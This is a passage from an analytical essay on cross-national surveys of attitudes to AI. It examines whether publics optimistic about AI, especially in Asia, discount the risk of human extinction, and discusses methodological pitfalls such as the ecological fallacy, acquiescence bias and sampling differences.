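Substantial overlap between excitement and nervousness is compatible with the affect heuristic. If the two feelings had a correlation of −0.4 across people, with the same bell curves as before, about 46% of Indians would still say they were both excited and nervous, compared with 50% if the feelings were unrelated. The overlap therefore counts much more against the claim that optimistic publics are unconcerned than against the claim that they are somewhat less concerned.

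### India's moods did not move together

If hope and fear were two ends of one scale, a rise in one should usually bring a fall in the other. In India, both rose between 2024 and 2025, nervousness by 14 percentage points and excitement by 2, according to Stanford HAI. Apeejay News reports that 66% were nervous and 65% were excited in 2025, so the 2024 figures were roughly 52% and 63%.

| Year | Excited | Nervous | Both, at least | Both, at most |
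|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 63% | 52% | 15% | 52% |
| 2025 | 65% | 66% | 31% | 65% |
| 2026 | 79% | 63% | 42% | 63% |

Nervousness jumped in the first year while excitement hardly changed. In the second year, excitement jumped by 14 points and nervousness fell by only 3. Both rose by more than ten points over the two years, which is difficult to explain if more hope simply means less fear.

The minimum overlap nearly tripled, but this does not prove that more people came to feel both, because an overlap of 45%, for example, is consistent with the figures for all three years. The Indian sample may also have changed. The share of respondents who said they had a good understanding of AI went from 67% in 2025 to 82% in 2026, a large rise for one year. Suresh Ramalingam, who runs Ipsos in India, said that the 2026 respondents were of higher social class and gave a more urban view. Some of the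 rise in excitement may therefore reflect a change in who was surveyed.

### "Equally concerned and excited"

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to Pew Research Center's balance question in 25 countries. Pew interviewed people by telephone in Japan and South Korea and face to face in India and Indonesia, so these samples did not depend on people who join online panels.

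| Country | More excited than concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 22% | 61% | 16% |
| Japan | 16% | 55% | 28% |
| Germany | 17% | 53% | 29% |
| Indonesia | 14% | 49% | 32% |
| India | 16% | 39% | 19% |
| United States | 10% | 38% | 50% |

The typical South Korean reported equal concern and excitement about AI. South Korea had the largest share of people who gave this answer among the 25 countries, and Japan had the second largest. South Koreans were the least likely to be mainly concerned, but only 22% were mainly excited.

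South Korea and Japan have almost the same share of people in Pew's middle group (61% and 55%), perhaps for nearly opposite reasons. In 2025, 69% of South Koreans told Ipsos that AI products excite them, so many in South Korea's middle group were probably excited and, if they meant what they said, about as concerned. They resemble the torn person in the table of imaginary respondents. Japanese respondents show little excitement and little nervousness in the Ipsos surveys, so Japan's middle group probably includes many people who are closer to the indifferent person in the table.

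Indonesia shows even more clearly how much the form of the question matters. In the spring of 2025, 80% of Indonesians in the Ipsos survey agreed that AI products excite them. In Pew's survey, at about the same time, only 14% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. If both surveys had sampled the same public, about two thirds of Indonesians would have been excited by AI products without being more excited than concerned. The samples differed somewhat, because Ipsos interviews people online and Pew's interviewers also met people who rarely use the internet, but this probably does not explain the whole gap.

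In India, about a quarter of the people Pew interviewed gave no answer to the question, and fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. Many probably had no attitude to report. The ambivalence in the Ipsos figures is therefore evidence about urban, connected Indians, a minority of the country.

Middle answers are also common in the West. More than half of Germans chose one, and Gallup (2026) found that 52% of Americans think AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Ambivalence makes it harder to infer from people's optimism that they are calm about AI, but it does not show that Asian publics are more worried than Western ones. In Pew's data, the share who are mainly concerned is far higher in the United States than in any of the four Asian countries in the table.

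### Optimists who fear for human survival

Being nervous about AI products is different from fearing extinction. An Indian respondent may be nervous because a bank's chatbot gave her the wrong balance, or because her nephew lost his job to software. To show that people can be optimistic about AI and still fear extinction, pollsters have to ask about benefits and human survival in the same survey. The clearest recent examples come from the United States, so they show that people can hold both views, but not how many people in Asia do.

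Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 34% thought it would do more good than harm, and 13% had no opinion. Even if everyone who expected more harm or had no opinion was concerned about survival, they would make up only 66% of the public. The other 7% must have come from the 34% who expected more good than harm, so at least a fifth of that group shared the concern.

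The true share is probably higher. It would be 73% if optimists were as concerned as everyone else, and the affect heuristic suggests a figure somewhat below that. But 35 of those 73 percentage points come from people who were only "somewhat" concerned. The calculation doesn't show that any optimists were very concerned, because the 38% who were could all be pessimists.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar mix of hope and fear. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but the public was optimistic about what AI could do for science. Pessimism was stronger overall, and people wanted to slow AI's development without stopping it. That is a natural choice for someone who sees both benefits and danger, since someone who saw only danger would have little reason to continue. However, harm to people is broader than extinction, and a respondent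 could have had a single fatal accident in mind.

The questions about benefits in these two polls concern daily life or science. Someone's optimism about getting help with homework may have nothing to do with much more powerful systems, so it would be better to ask about the hopes and dangers of the same kind of AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, did this in a survey of Americans about "superhuman" AI. Majorities accepted its benefits as good reasons to develop it and its risks as good reasons not to. Two majorities of the same sample must overlap, so some people found both kinds of reason good. However, respondents may call a reason "good" without finding it decisive.

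### What hopeful AI researchers thought about extinction

The most detailed figures on people who hold both views come from AI researchers. In October 2023, before most of today's AI systems existed, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked them to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

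About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Among all the researchers, 64% put some probability on both extremes. Grace and colleagues note that an axis from optimism to pessimism is too simple to represent such views.

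The format of the question makes this result more striking. The five numbers had to add up to 100%, so any point a researcher gave to a good outcome could not go to a bad one. Researchers therefore had to trade hope against fear, much as they would in a balance question, and many still expressed a good deal of both.

Optimists were, however, less likely than other researchers to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Only 48% of them did so, compared with 58% of all researchers, which implies a figure of about 78% among the rest. Knowing that a researcher was an optimist was therefore a reason to expect less concern about extinction, but it would have been wrong to assume that the researcher dismissed the risk.

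In one comparison connected to Asia, Grace and colleagues grouped the researchers by where they took their first degree. The table gives each group's median answer, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Outcome | Degree from Asia | Degree from North America |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |
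| Separate questions: human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 10% | 5% |

The researchers with Asian degrees were more hopeful, but they gave no less weight to the worst outcome, and on the separate questions they gave it more. They also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than the other researchers did. The argument from power predicts this pattern, in which people who expect more from AI also see more to fear.

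The comparison is only suggestive. People tend to give round numbers, so 5% and 10% are just one step apart, and the separate questions also covered disempowerment, which is broader than extinction. Researchers who publish at international conferences know far more about AI than the public does, and many people with Asian degrees work in the West. Only 15% of those contacted took part. Results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a self-selected audience at Harvard University gave a median of 40–60% before the event on a slightly different version of one of these questions.

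### Does good news about AI make people less afraid of extinction?

Polls can show that people hold both views, but an experiment can better test whether hope reduces fear. Efendic and colleagues found that reading about a technology's benefits made people think it less risky, but they did not ask about AI or extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is much closer to the question. It reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity, some read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's potential benefits.

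The study's main aim was to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI is already doing. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their considerable worry about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but notes that talk of extinction might still draw funding or regulators' attention away from present harms.

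Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more afraid of catastrophe without becoming less concerned about bias or lost jobs. This weakens one version of the inference from optimism to discounted risk, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of concern, so that a public absorbed by one thing has less left for another. The result concerns two fears rather than a hope and a fear, but if one fear does not displace another, it is less obvious that hope must displace fear.

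They also found that people were much more worried about present harms than about existential risk. Even strong nervousness about AI products may therefore be a poor measure of fear of extinction. The finding also complicates the contrast between East and West, because many Americans and Britons discount extinction too, if discounting it means giving it less weight than other dangers.

The group that read about benefits could provide the most direct test of whether optimism lowers concern about extinction. The published abstract and the University of Zurich's announcement, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, report how the existential headlines affected people's worries, but not how the hopeful ones affected worry about existential risk.

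If the hopeful headlines made people less worried about extinction, that would be evidence that the affect heuristic applies to extinction risk. If their worry didn't change, that would suggest they judge extinction separately from AI's everyday usefulness, provided that the headlines were strong enough to change their view of the benefits. Worry might even rise, because a report that AI has discovered a drug is also evidence that AI is powerful.

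Even a clear fall in worry would be hard to generalise to Asia, because the participants were American and British. Many of them probably began with a low opinion of AI, which good news could improve a lot. In India or South Korea, where most people in the Ipsos surveys already call AI products exciting, another favourable headline might have very little effect.

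## The case that national averages cannot decide the matter

Pollsters usually publish a single national percentage for each answer. An analyst who thinks optimistic people fear AI less can cite countries where hope is high and fear is low, while one who thinks hope and fear are separate can cite countries where both are high. Survey methodologists have reasons to distrust both arguments, because national percentages don't show whether the same people are hopeful and afraid, and the same percentage may mean different things in Japan and India.

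Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed research on attitudes to AI, mainly from the United States and Britain. They concluded that results depend heavily on how questions are worded, who is asked and when, and they warned against applying Western findings to other regions.

### What averages hide about individuals

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson used 1930 US census figures to show how badly group averages can mislead about individuals. About 10% of immigrants aged ten or over were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States, so among individuals the correlation between being an immigrant and being illiterate was slightly positive, at 0.118. But across the country's nine regions, those with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, and the correlation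 was −0.619. Someone who had only the regional percentages would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives. The likely reason for the reversal is that immigrants tended to settle where most native-born people could read.

Social scientists now use the term "ecological fallacy" for this mistake of inferring how two things are related in individuals from how their averages are related across groups. Robinson explained it with a two-by-two table. The regional percentages depend only on the row and column totals, and many different sets of values in the four inner cells fit the same totals. The correlation among people depends on those inner cells, so the percentages alone don't determine it.

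Group averages can exaggerate the strength of a relation even when they give the right direction. Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to be illiterate, and the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203 among individuals. It rose to 0.773 when Robinson compared the 48 states and to 0.946 when he compared the nine regions. A strong correlation between countries therefore does not show that the correlation is strong among the people who live in them.

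Psychologists have made the same mistake with countries. *Mind the level* (Kuppens and Pollet, 2014) discusses a paper that found a correlation of −0.50 between how religious a country is and how satisfied its people are with their lives. But among individuals, religious people tend to be more satisfied.

Attitudes to AI are another example. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers from 24 countries and territories to a World Values Survey question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Within every sample, optimism about science was among the best predictors of a favourable answer. Yet the group of countries with the most favourable view of AI, which the paper labels religious-traditional, was not especially optimistic about science.

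### Three invented countries

The figures in this table are invented. Pollsters in each country ask 100 people whether AI will do more good than harm, and whether they worry that it will cause human extinction.

| Invented country | Optimists | Worried about extinction | Worried optimists | Worried non-optimists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arland | 80 | 30 | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Borland | 60 | 50 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
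| Corland | 40 | 70 | 28 of 40 (70%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |

In each country the optimists are exactly as worried as everyone else. But a newspaper would normally print only the first two columns of figures, where worry rises by 20 points each time optimism falls by 20 (a correlation of −1), and readers would probably conclude that optimists don't worry. Arlanders might be hopeful because AI has improved their hospitals, and calm because they trust their government to switch off a dangerous machine.

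Combining the data from all 300 people would not solve the problem. Of the 180 optimists, 46% are worried, compared with 57% of the 120 others, but only because so many of the optimists live in Arland. To avoid this, an analyst has to compare people with others in their own country.

The published totals give only a range for the number of people who are both optimistic and worried, as they do for excitement and nervousness in the Ipsos surveys. Arland could have as few as 10 worried optimists, if every non-optimist is also worried, or as many as 30, if no non-optimist is worried.

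The example does not rule out one argument for the inference. The claim about Asia concerns publics, and Arland's public is less worried than Corland's. If the same pattern held across many real countries, an analyst could reasonably guess that the public in another hopeful country was calm, even if optimists within each country were no calmer than other people there.

To establish such a pattern, pollsters would have to ask people in many countries directly about extinction, and they would then no longer need to infer those countries' fear from their optimism. They would also need more countries than it might seem, because, as Kuppens and Pollet point out, neighbouring countries share much of their history and so are not independent cases. When they reanalysed a study that linked a country's age to its environmental record, the estimated effect fell by 54% once they accounted for region.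 Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore may likewise provide fewer than four independent cases of how optimism relates to fear.

Reasoning from individuals to countries is no safer than reasoning from countries to individuals. The rough estimate that about 30% of Chinese people see as much danger in AI as the more worried half of Americans assumes that a correlation among individuals also applies to the gap between the two countries. Robinson's data on immigrants show that the correlation between groups can even have the opposite sign from the one among individuals.

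### Agreeing, choosing extremes and sitting in the middle

Countries also differ in how often people agree with survey statements regardless of their content, choose the ends of an answer scale, or choose its middle.

The evidence on Japan is fairly consistent. Harzing's *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) summarises her study of 26 countries, in which Japanese respondents agreed least, disagreed most and chose the midpoint most often. In Courtright and Pashupati's *Lost in translation?*, an online survey of 20,000 people in ten countries, Japanese respondents also avoided the extremes and favoured the middle. Indian respondents often gave extreme answers in both studies. The studies differ on China, where Harzing found few extreme answers and Courtright and Pashupati found many, so it would be hard to choose a correction for Chinese answers.

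*When Difference Doesn't Mean Different* (Moss, 2026), an Ipsos paper, compares how people rate companies across countries. India, Indonesia and China often score high. Japan is at or near the bottom on almost every measure. South Korea is near the bottom on how close people feel to brands and how proud they are of their employer, but not on willingness to recommend a company. In 2016, 27% of Japanese customers gave their bank at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% in Puerto Rico. Japanese banks are unlikely to be that much worse, and the gap is larger than the one between China and the United States on excitement about AI.

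Ipsos' results on AI fit these habits suspiciously well in two countries. Japanese respondents are neither excited nor nervous, and Indian respondents are both.

Acquiescence could distort answers about extinction as well. If a share *a* of respondents agree with everything and a share *t* of the rest sincerely agree, the pollster will record

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *t*.

If 30% of sincere respondents in both India and Japan thought AI would cause extinction, but 25% of Indians and 5% of Japanese agreed with whatever they read, a poll would show about 48% agreement in India and 34% in Japan. The same habit would also inflate Indians' agreement with hopeful statements, so a commentator could use such polls to support either side.

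Analysts can't measure each country's acquiescence once and subtract it from every survey. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, cite earlier work in which estimates of national acquiescence from different surveys correlated at 0.5 to 0.7. The habit is real and lasting, but a correction from one survey would fit another only roughly. Their own study of 55 cultural groups in 33 nations found that which cultures acquiesce most also depends on the question format. Acquiescence was strongest in cultures that value harmony and similarity to others when people rated their agreement with statements, but strongest in cultures that value self-reliance when people rated how much they resembled a person in a short description.

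### Does a question mean the same thing in two languages?

A translator may choose a word for "nervous" that is closer to "tense" or one closer to "afraid", and the choice could change how many people agree. If a survey has several questions about the same attitude, statisticians can check for such problems with a test of measurement invariance, which has three levels.

1. The questions group together in the same way in every country.
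2. A given change in the underlying attitude changes people's answers by the same amount everywhere. Analysts can then compare relationships, such as how closely optimism and worry go together in two countries.
3. People with the same attitude give the same answers wherever they live. Only then can analysts safely compare averages.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) applied this test to answers from 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and Taiwan. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The questions passed the first two levels, but passed the third only when the researchers separated lethal from non-lethal uses instead of combining them in a single scale.

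This result is about weapons, and a set of questions about extinction might do better or worse. But it shows that a professional survey can support comparisons of relationships without supporting comparisons of averages. Most polls on AI can't be tested this way, because they use only one question each for excitement, nervousness and extinction.

The World Values Survey also has only one question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari note that it is impossible to tell from the survey's shared codebook whether the national translations are equivalent. Nobody in the Singapore sample is recorded as answering "not heard of AI", although 4,730 of the 40,960 respondents overall are. Perhaps every Singaporean in the sample had heard of AI, but the questionnaire there may just have been different.

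The language of a poll affects people's answers even when the translation is good. Harzing reports that answers differ less between countries when people respond in English than in their own language. A poll that Singaporeans or Indians take in English may therefore understate how much they differ from Americans.

### What half of Americans agreed to in 2023

Agree-disagree statements can produce puzzling results within a single country too. In mid-2023, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues asked 1,099 American adults how far they agreed with a series of statements in the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025).

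| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 47.9% |
| Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems | 57.2% |
| The safety of AI is one of the most important issues in the world today | 72.4% |
| I support granting legal rights to robots/AIs | 26.8% |

The percentages agreeing with the first two statements, which look like opposites, add up to only about 105. At least 5% of respondents must therefore have agreed with both, plus a share equal to those who agreed with neither. If the two answers were unrelated, about 27% would have agreed with both. Most of the result could come from some people expecting extinction and others expecting control.

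Acquiescence probably explains the respondents who agreed with both statements better than ambivalence does. Ambivalence can explain why someone is both excited and nervous, because these are feelings. But the two AIMS statements are forecasts, and believing one is a reason to doubt the other. A person could reconcile them by imagining a terrorist who uses a perfectly controllable AI to kill everyone, but few respondents are likely to have thought of that. The scale also had no midpoint, so people with weak opinions had to lean one way or choose "no opinion", and "somewhat agree" counted as agreement.

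The statement about legal rights puts a limit on this explanation. Only 26.8% agreed with it, so no more than 26.8% can have agreed with everything. Even if that many did, about 29% of the remaining respondents must have agreed that extinction is likely. (People who agree only with statements they are unsure about would escape this check.)

Anthis and colleagues also asked how concerned people were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 51.5% were very or somewhat concerned. Respondents chose from a scale running from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned" and had no statement to agree with, so acquiescence is a poor explanation for Americans' fear of extinction as a whole, even if it inflated the 47.9%.

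Ambivalence better explains why a worried public also expects benefits. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that many people in the United States and Britain hold mixed or even inconsistent views.

This evidence doesn't show how common either habit is in Asia. But if people who expect humanity to stay in control can also agree with a statement about extinction, a high figure from India, where acquiescence may be stronger, would need the same scrutiny.

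### Who answers, and what they have heard

Ipsos interviews people online in most countries. In Japan and South Korea, where nearly everyone uses the internet, an online sample can resemble the adult population fairly well. In India, Ipsos conducts most of its interviews face to face, but its sample still leans towards urban, educated people. Pew Research Center interviewed a national sample of Indians and found that they knew much less about AI. The table compares Pew's figures with the share of Ipsos' 2025 respondents who said they had a good understanding of what AI is.

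| Country | Heard or read a lot about AI | A little | Nothing at all | Don't know or no answer | Good understanding of AI (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 14% | 32% | 35% | 19% | 67% |
| South Korea | 21% | 57% | 21% | 1% | 70% |
| Japan | 53% | 36% | 11% | 0% | 41% |
| United States | 47% | 48% | 5% | 0% | 66% |

The difference between the two surveys in India is largely what we would expect from their samples. The contrast between Japan and South Korea is harder to explain. Japanese people were more than twice as likely as South Koreans to say they had heard a lot about AI, but far less likely to say they understood it, so the two surveys support opposite conclusions about which public is better informed. Japanese respondents may be more modest, South Koreans may have a higher standard for "a lot", or the translations may differ.

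An opinion on extinction is also hard to interpret when the person giving it has heard little about AI. Pew's interviewers began by explaining that AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. A farmer who has just learned this would probably find it bizarre to be asked whether AI could kill everyone. He might say "no" out of puzzlement, or "yes" out of politeness to an interviewer who seems to think the danger is real, and he could change his answer after one conversation with a neighbour.

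People who have never heard of AI presumably don't worry that it will cause extinction. In that sense they discount the risk, but not because they are optimistic. A national sample of Indians might therefore show little worry about extinction while an urban sample showed a lot, and both could be accurate. Anyone who says that "the Indian public" discounts the risk has to specify whether they mean the national population or the urban one.

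How analysts handle "don't know" answers can matter as much as whom they ask. Flanders and Nungsari found that their estimate of the share of people who had any view of AI could shift by up to 32.4 percentage points, depending on how they counted those answers. When a published percentage leaves out the undecided, readers can mistake the views of a small, informed minority for those of the whole country.

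### What still holds despite these problems

The methodologists' objections do not account for every difference between countries. In Ipsos' 2026 survey, 79% of Indians and 36% of Australians agreed that AI products excite them. For acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, to explain this gap alone, 67% of Indian respondents would have to agree with every statement and the rest would have to agree at the Australian rate. But then at least 67% would also have agreed that AI makes them nervous, and only 63% did.

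People who agree with everything add the same number to both the "excited" and "nervous" statements, so they cannot change which one more people agree with. More Indians were excited than nervous, and far more Australians were nervous than excited. Blanket agreement cannot have produced this difference, though some of it may come from India's urban sample.

Strong opinions can also override a country's usual answering habits. In the surveys Moss describes, China ranked last among 49 countries and territories in agreeing that the economy is rigged for the rich and powerful, and Indonesia was close to it, although both often score high on other questions. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise their country. South Korea, which often scores low, was among the higher scorers. Moss adds that the usual pattern returned when questions turned to people's own experience. That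 might suggest that answering habits affect responses to "AI makes me nervous" more than forecasts of extinction, but the distinction is unclear, since the paper's example of a personal question is whether the world is changing too fast.

Comparisons within one country avoid many of these difficulties. An Indian optimist and an Indian pessimist who take the same poll in the same language read the same words, and any habits they share cannot explain why their answers differ. For similar reasons, Moss considers trends within a single country reliable, as long as the pollster keeps recruiting the same kind of people.

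Even so, people within a country differ in how readily they agree with survey statements, which can make optimism and worry about extinction look related when they are not. Suppose 20 out of 100 people agree with everything. Of the other 80, half are optimistic and half are worried about extinction, with no connection between the two. In a poll of all 100, 67% of optimists would say they were worried, compared with 50% of everyone else. The gap would come entirely from the 20 people who agree with everything, because they count as both optimistic and worried.

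Something similar may have affected the nine-country survey on military AI. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but these people were more supportive. The team suggests that some respondents regard military AI as a strategic necessity. A habit of giving high ratings could also have contributed, since respondents rated both risk and support on seven-point scales.

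A pollster could avoid the problem by asking people to rank dangers instead of asking whether they agree with statements about them. Harzing and her colleagues found that ranking eliminated the effects of people's tendencies to agree, to choose extreme answers, or to choose the midpoint, because respondents cannot give every item the same rank.

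## What Asian respondents said when asked directly about extinction

Few pollsters have asked people in Asia directly about extinction, and the two largest surveys to do so seem to contradict each other. In October 2023, 56% of South Koreans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, the highest share in nine countries. Six months later, only 17% of students at two elite Chinese universities agreed that AI could threaten the human race. Both groups were hopeful about AI, so someone could cite the Korean figure to argue that optimists take extinction seriously or the Chinese figure to argue that they dismiss it.

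### South Korea came first of nine countries

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned and published the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. The polling company Deltapoll interviewed people online between 9 and 13 October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. It surveyed 1,137 adults in Japan, 1,134 in Singapore and 1,142 in South Korea, and samples across all the countries ranged from 1,090 in Britain to 1,164 in Germany. Deltapoll weighted each sample to represent the country's adults.

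Respondents said how much they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also said whether they thought AI has more benefits or more risks.

| Country | Agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority | Largest group on benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 56% (highest) | More benefits |
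| Singapore | Between 40% and 56% | More benefits |
| Italy | Between 40% and 56% | More benefits |
| Japan | Between 40% and 56% | More risks |
| Britain, Canada, France, United States | Between 40% and 56% | More risks |
| Germany | 40% (lowest) | More risks |

The centre's summary gives exact figures only for the highest and lowest countries; those for Japan and Singapore are in separate data tables. The summary also quotes the sentence without the words "from AI". Respondents to a survey about AI probably took it to mean extinction from AI, but if the questionnaire also left those words out, some may have been agreeing about extinction in general.

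South Korea's result counts against the idea that optimistic publics discount the risk of extinction, at least when comparing whole countries. If they did, South Korea should have been near the bottom of the table and Germany near the top. The gap of 16 percentage points between them is far too large to be sampling error, which is about four points for a difference between two samples of this size.

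The country most concerned about extinction leaned towards AI's benefits and the least concerned leaned towards its risks, but this doesn't show that hope makes a public more concerned. Three of the nine countries leaned towards benefits and six towards risks, so this pattern would appear about a quarter of the time (3/9 × 6/8) even if leaning towards benefits were unrelated to concern about extinction. The result is some evidence against a strong negative relation between countries, but it is fairly easy to explain if there is no relation.

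National figures also don't show whether the hopeful South Koreans were the ones who agreed. But no more than 13% of people disagreed with the sentence in any of the nine countries, which limits how many optimists could have done so. If 40% of South Koreans saw more benefits than risks, then even if everyone who disagreed was an optimist, at least 27 of every 40 optimists would have agreed or taken no side. Only a minority of optimists could therefore have rejected the priority outright.

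At least 31% of respondents in South Korea and at least 47% in Germany neither agreed nor disagreed, so most Germans who didn't agree had not rejected the idea. When Elsey and Moss put the sentence to Americans in June 2023, 26% disagreed, at least twice the share in Deltapoll's American sample four months later. It is more likely that Deltapoll's respondents found it easier to avoid choosing than that American opinion changed that much in those four months.

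A tendency to agree with survey statements does not explain South Korea's first place well, because South Korea did not come first on two other questions Deltapoll asked. Britain and Singapore had the highest share agreeing that independent experts should test powerful AI, at 76%, and Italy had the highest support for a government-backed institute to evaluate it, at 65%. Japan was lowest on both, at 59% and 51%, yet the Japanese were at least as willing as the Germans to call extinction a global priority. Because people in Japan seldom agree with survey statements, as these low figures would suggest, their answers may understate how seriously they take the risk.

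### Agreeing to a priority without worrying

A respondent who thinks extinction is very unlikely might still agree with the statement because so much would be lost if it happened. The statement also places nuclear war among the world's priorities, so people with a nuclear-armed neighbour may be unusually ready to agree with it, whatever they think of AI.

People can believe a danger is likely without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted for the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two.

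These voters believed in the danger without making it a priority. Deltapoll's respondents could call preventing extinction a priority without believing in the danger, since they did not have to choose between it and other priorities. South Korea's 56% is good evidence that many people there see preventing extinction as a proper task for governments, but much weaker evidence of how likely they think extinction is or how much it frightens them.

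### The students who saw little threat

The strongest evidence that optimists discount the risk comes from a Beijing study, *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024). Over three days in April 2024, Corvino and Li questioned 518 students at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua University, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited through "Treehole", a pair of online platforms, one for each university, that only its current students can use.

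Of the 1,028 students, 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7% disagreed. Only 17% agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat to humanity, while 64% disagreed and 19% were neutral or unsure. These results are consistent with the inference that publics optimistic about AI's benefits discount the risk of extinction.

Corvino and Li copied several questions from American polls, so the table sets the students' answers beside those of American adults, mostly from 2023.

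| Question | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 48% |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agreed | 44% thought extinction from AI very or somewhat likely |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
| Worried little or not at all about AI's effects on daily life | 49% | 72% |
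| Large AI projects should pause for six months | 35% | 51% to 61%, depending on the poll |
| AI's place among possible causes of human extinction | Last | Last |

The Chinese and American figures in the second row are far apart, but they come from different questions. Americans estimated how likely extinction was. According to Corvino and Li's article, the students were asked how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the human race, yet the article reports their answers as agreement that it could. A student who thinks the danger is real but a century away might agree that it exists and still say she isn't worried. Without knowing which question the students had in mind, we can't tell whether the 17% measures belief or worry.

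The row on daily life shows the opposite pattern. The students expected much more good from AI than Americans did, but fewer of them said they were unworried by its effects. Even if every neutral answer is counted as unworried, the students' share rises only to 69%, still slightly below the American figure. If optimism generally made people less worried, the students should have been less worried than Americans here too.

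Corvino and Li also found that only half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than people, which suggests another explanation for their low level of concern. Someone who doubts that AI will ever surpass people has little reason to fear that it will cause extinction, whatever benefits they expect from it. If everyone who saw a threat was in the half that expected AI to surpass people, then about 35% of that half saw one, twice the share among all the students.

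Familiarity with AI does not seem to have made the students expect more of it. Students at Tsinghua, which has a stronger focus on science, reported more familiarity with AI than students at Peking University, but were less inclined to think that it would surpass human intelligence. AI has advanced a great deal since April 2024, so students who were calm because they thought AI was weak may have changed their minds.

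### What the totals allow about optimists

Most of the optimistic students also rejected the threat. The same students answered both questions, with 80% optimistic and 64% rejecting the threat. Those shares add up to 144%, so at least 44% of the students must have done both, which is more than half of the optimists.

The inference also depends on optimists being less worried about extinction than other people, but the totals don't show whether they are. The table gives the range of possibilities for each group.

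| Group | Rejected the threat, at least | Rejected the threat, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists (80% of the students) | 55% | 80% |
| Everyone else (20%) | 0% | 100% |

The published totals fit two opposite extremes, though both are unlikely. In one, 80% of the optimists and none of the others rejected the threat of extinction, so optimism would strongly predict a lack of worry. In the other, 55% of the optimists and all of the others rejected it, which would make the optimists the more worried group.

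The overlap between optimism and concern about extinction is just as uncertain. The 80% who expected more good than harm and the 17% who agreed that AI could threaten the human race add up to less than 100%, so there may be no overlap at all. It is also possible that everyone who saw a threat was an optimist, in which case about 22% of the optimists saw one. But at least a fifth of the optimists either agreed that AI could be a threat or took no side, so it can't be true that nearly all of them dismissed the danger.

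### Last among extinctions, second among AI's dangers

Corvino and Li asked the students to rank the items on two lists, and AI catastrophe placed very differently on each. On a list of possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. It received the fewest first-place votes and the lowest total score.

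Americans had also put AI last when Rethink Priorities gave them a similar list in 2023. About 4% chose it as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. The American public was much less optimistic about AI than the Chinese students were, so the students' low ranking of AI is poor evidence of a view peculiar to China or to optimists.

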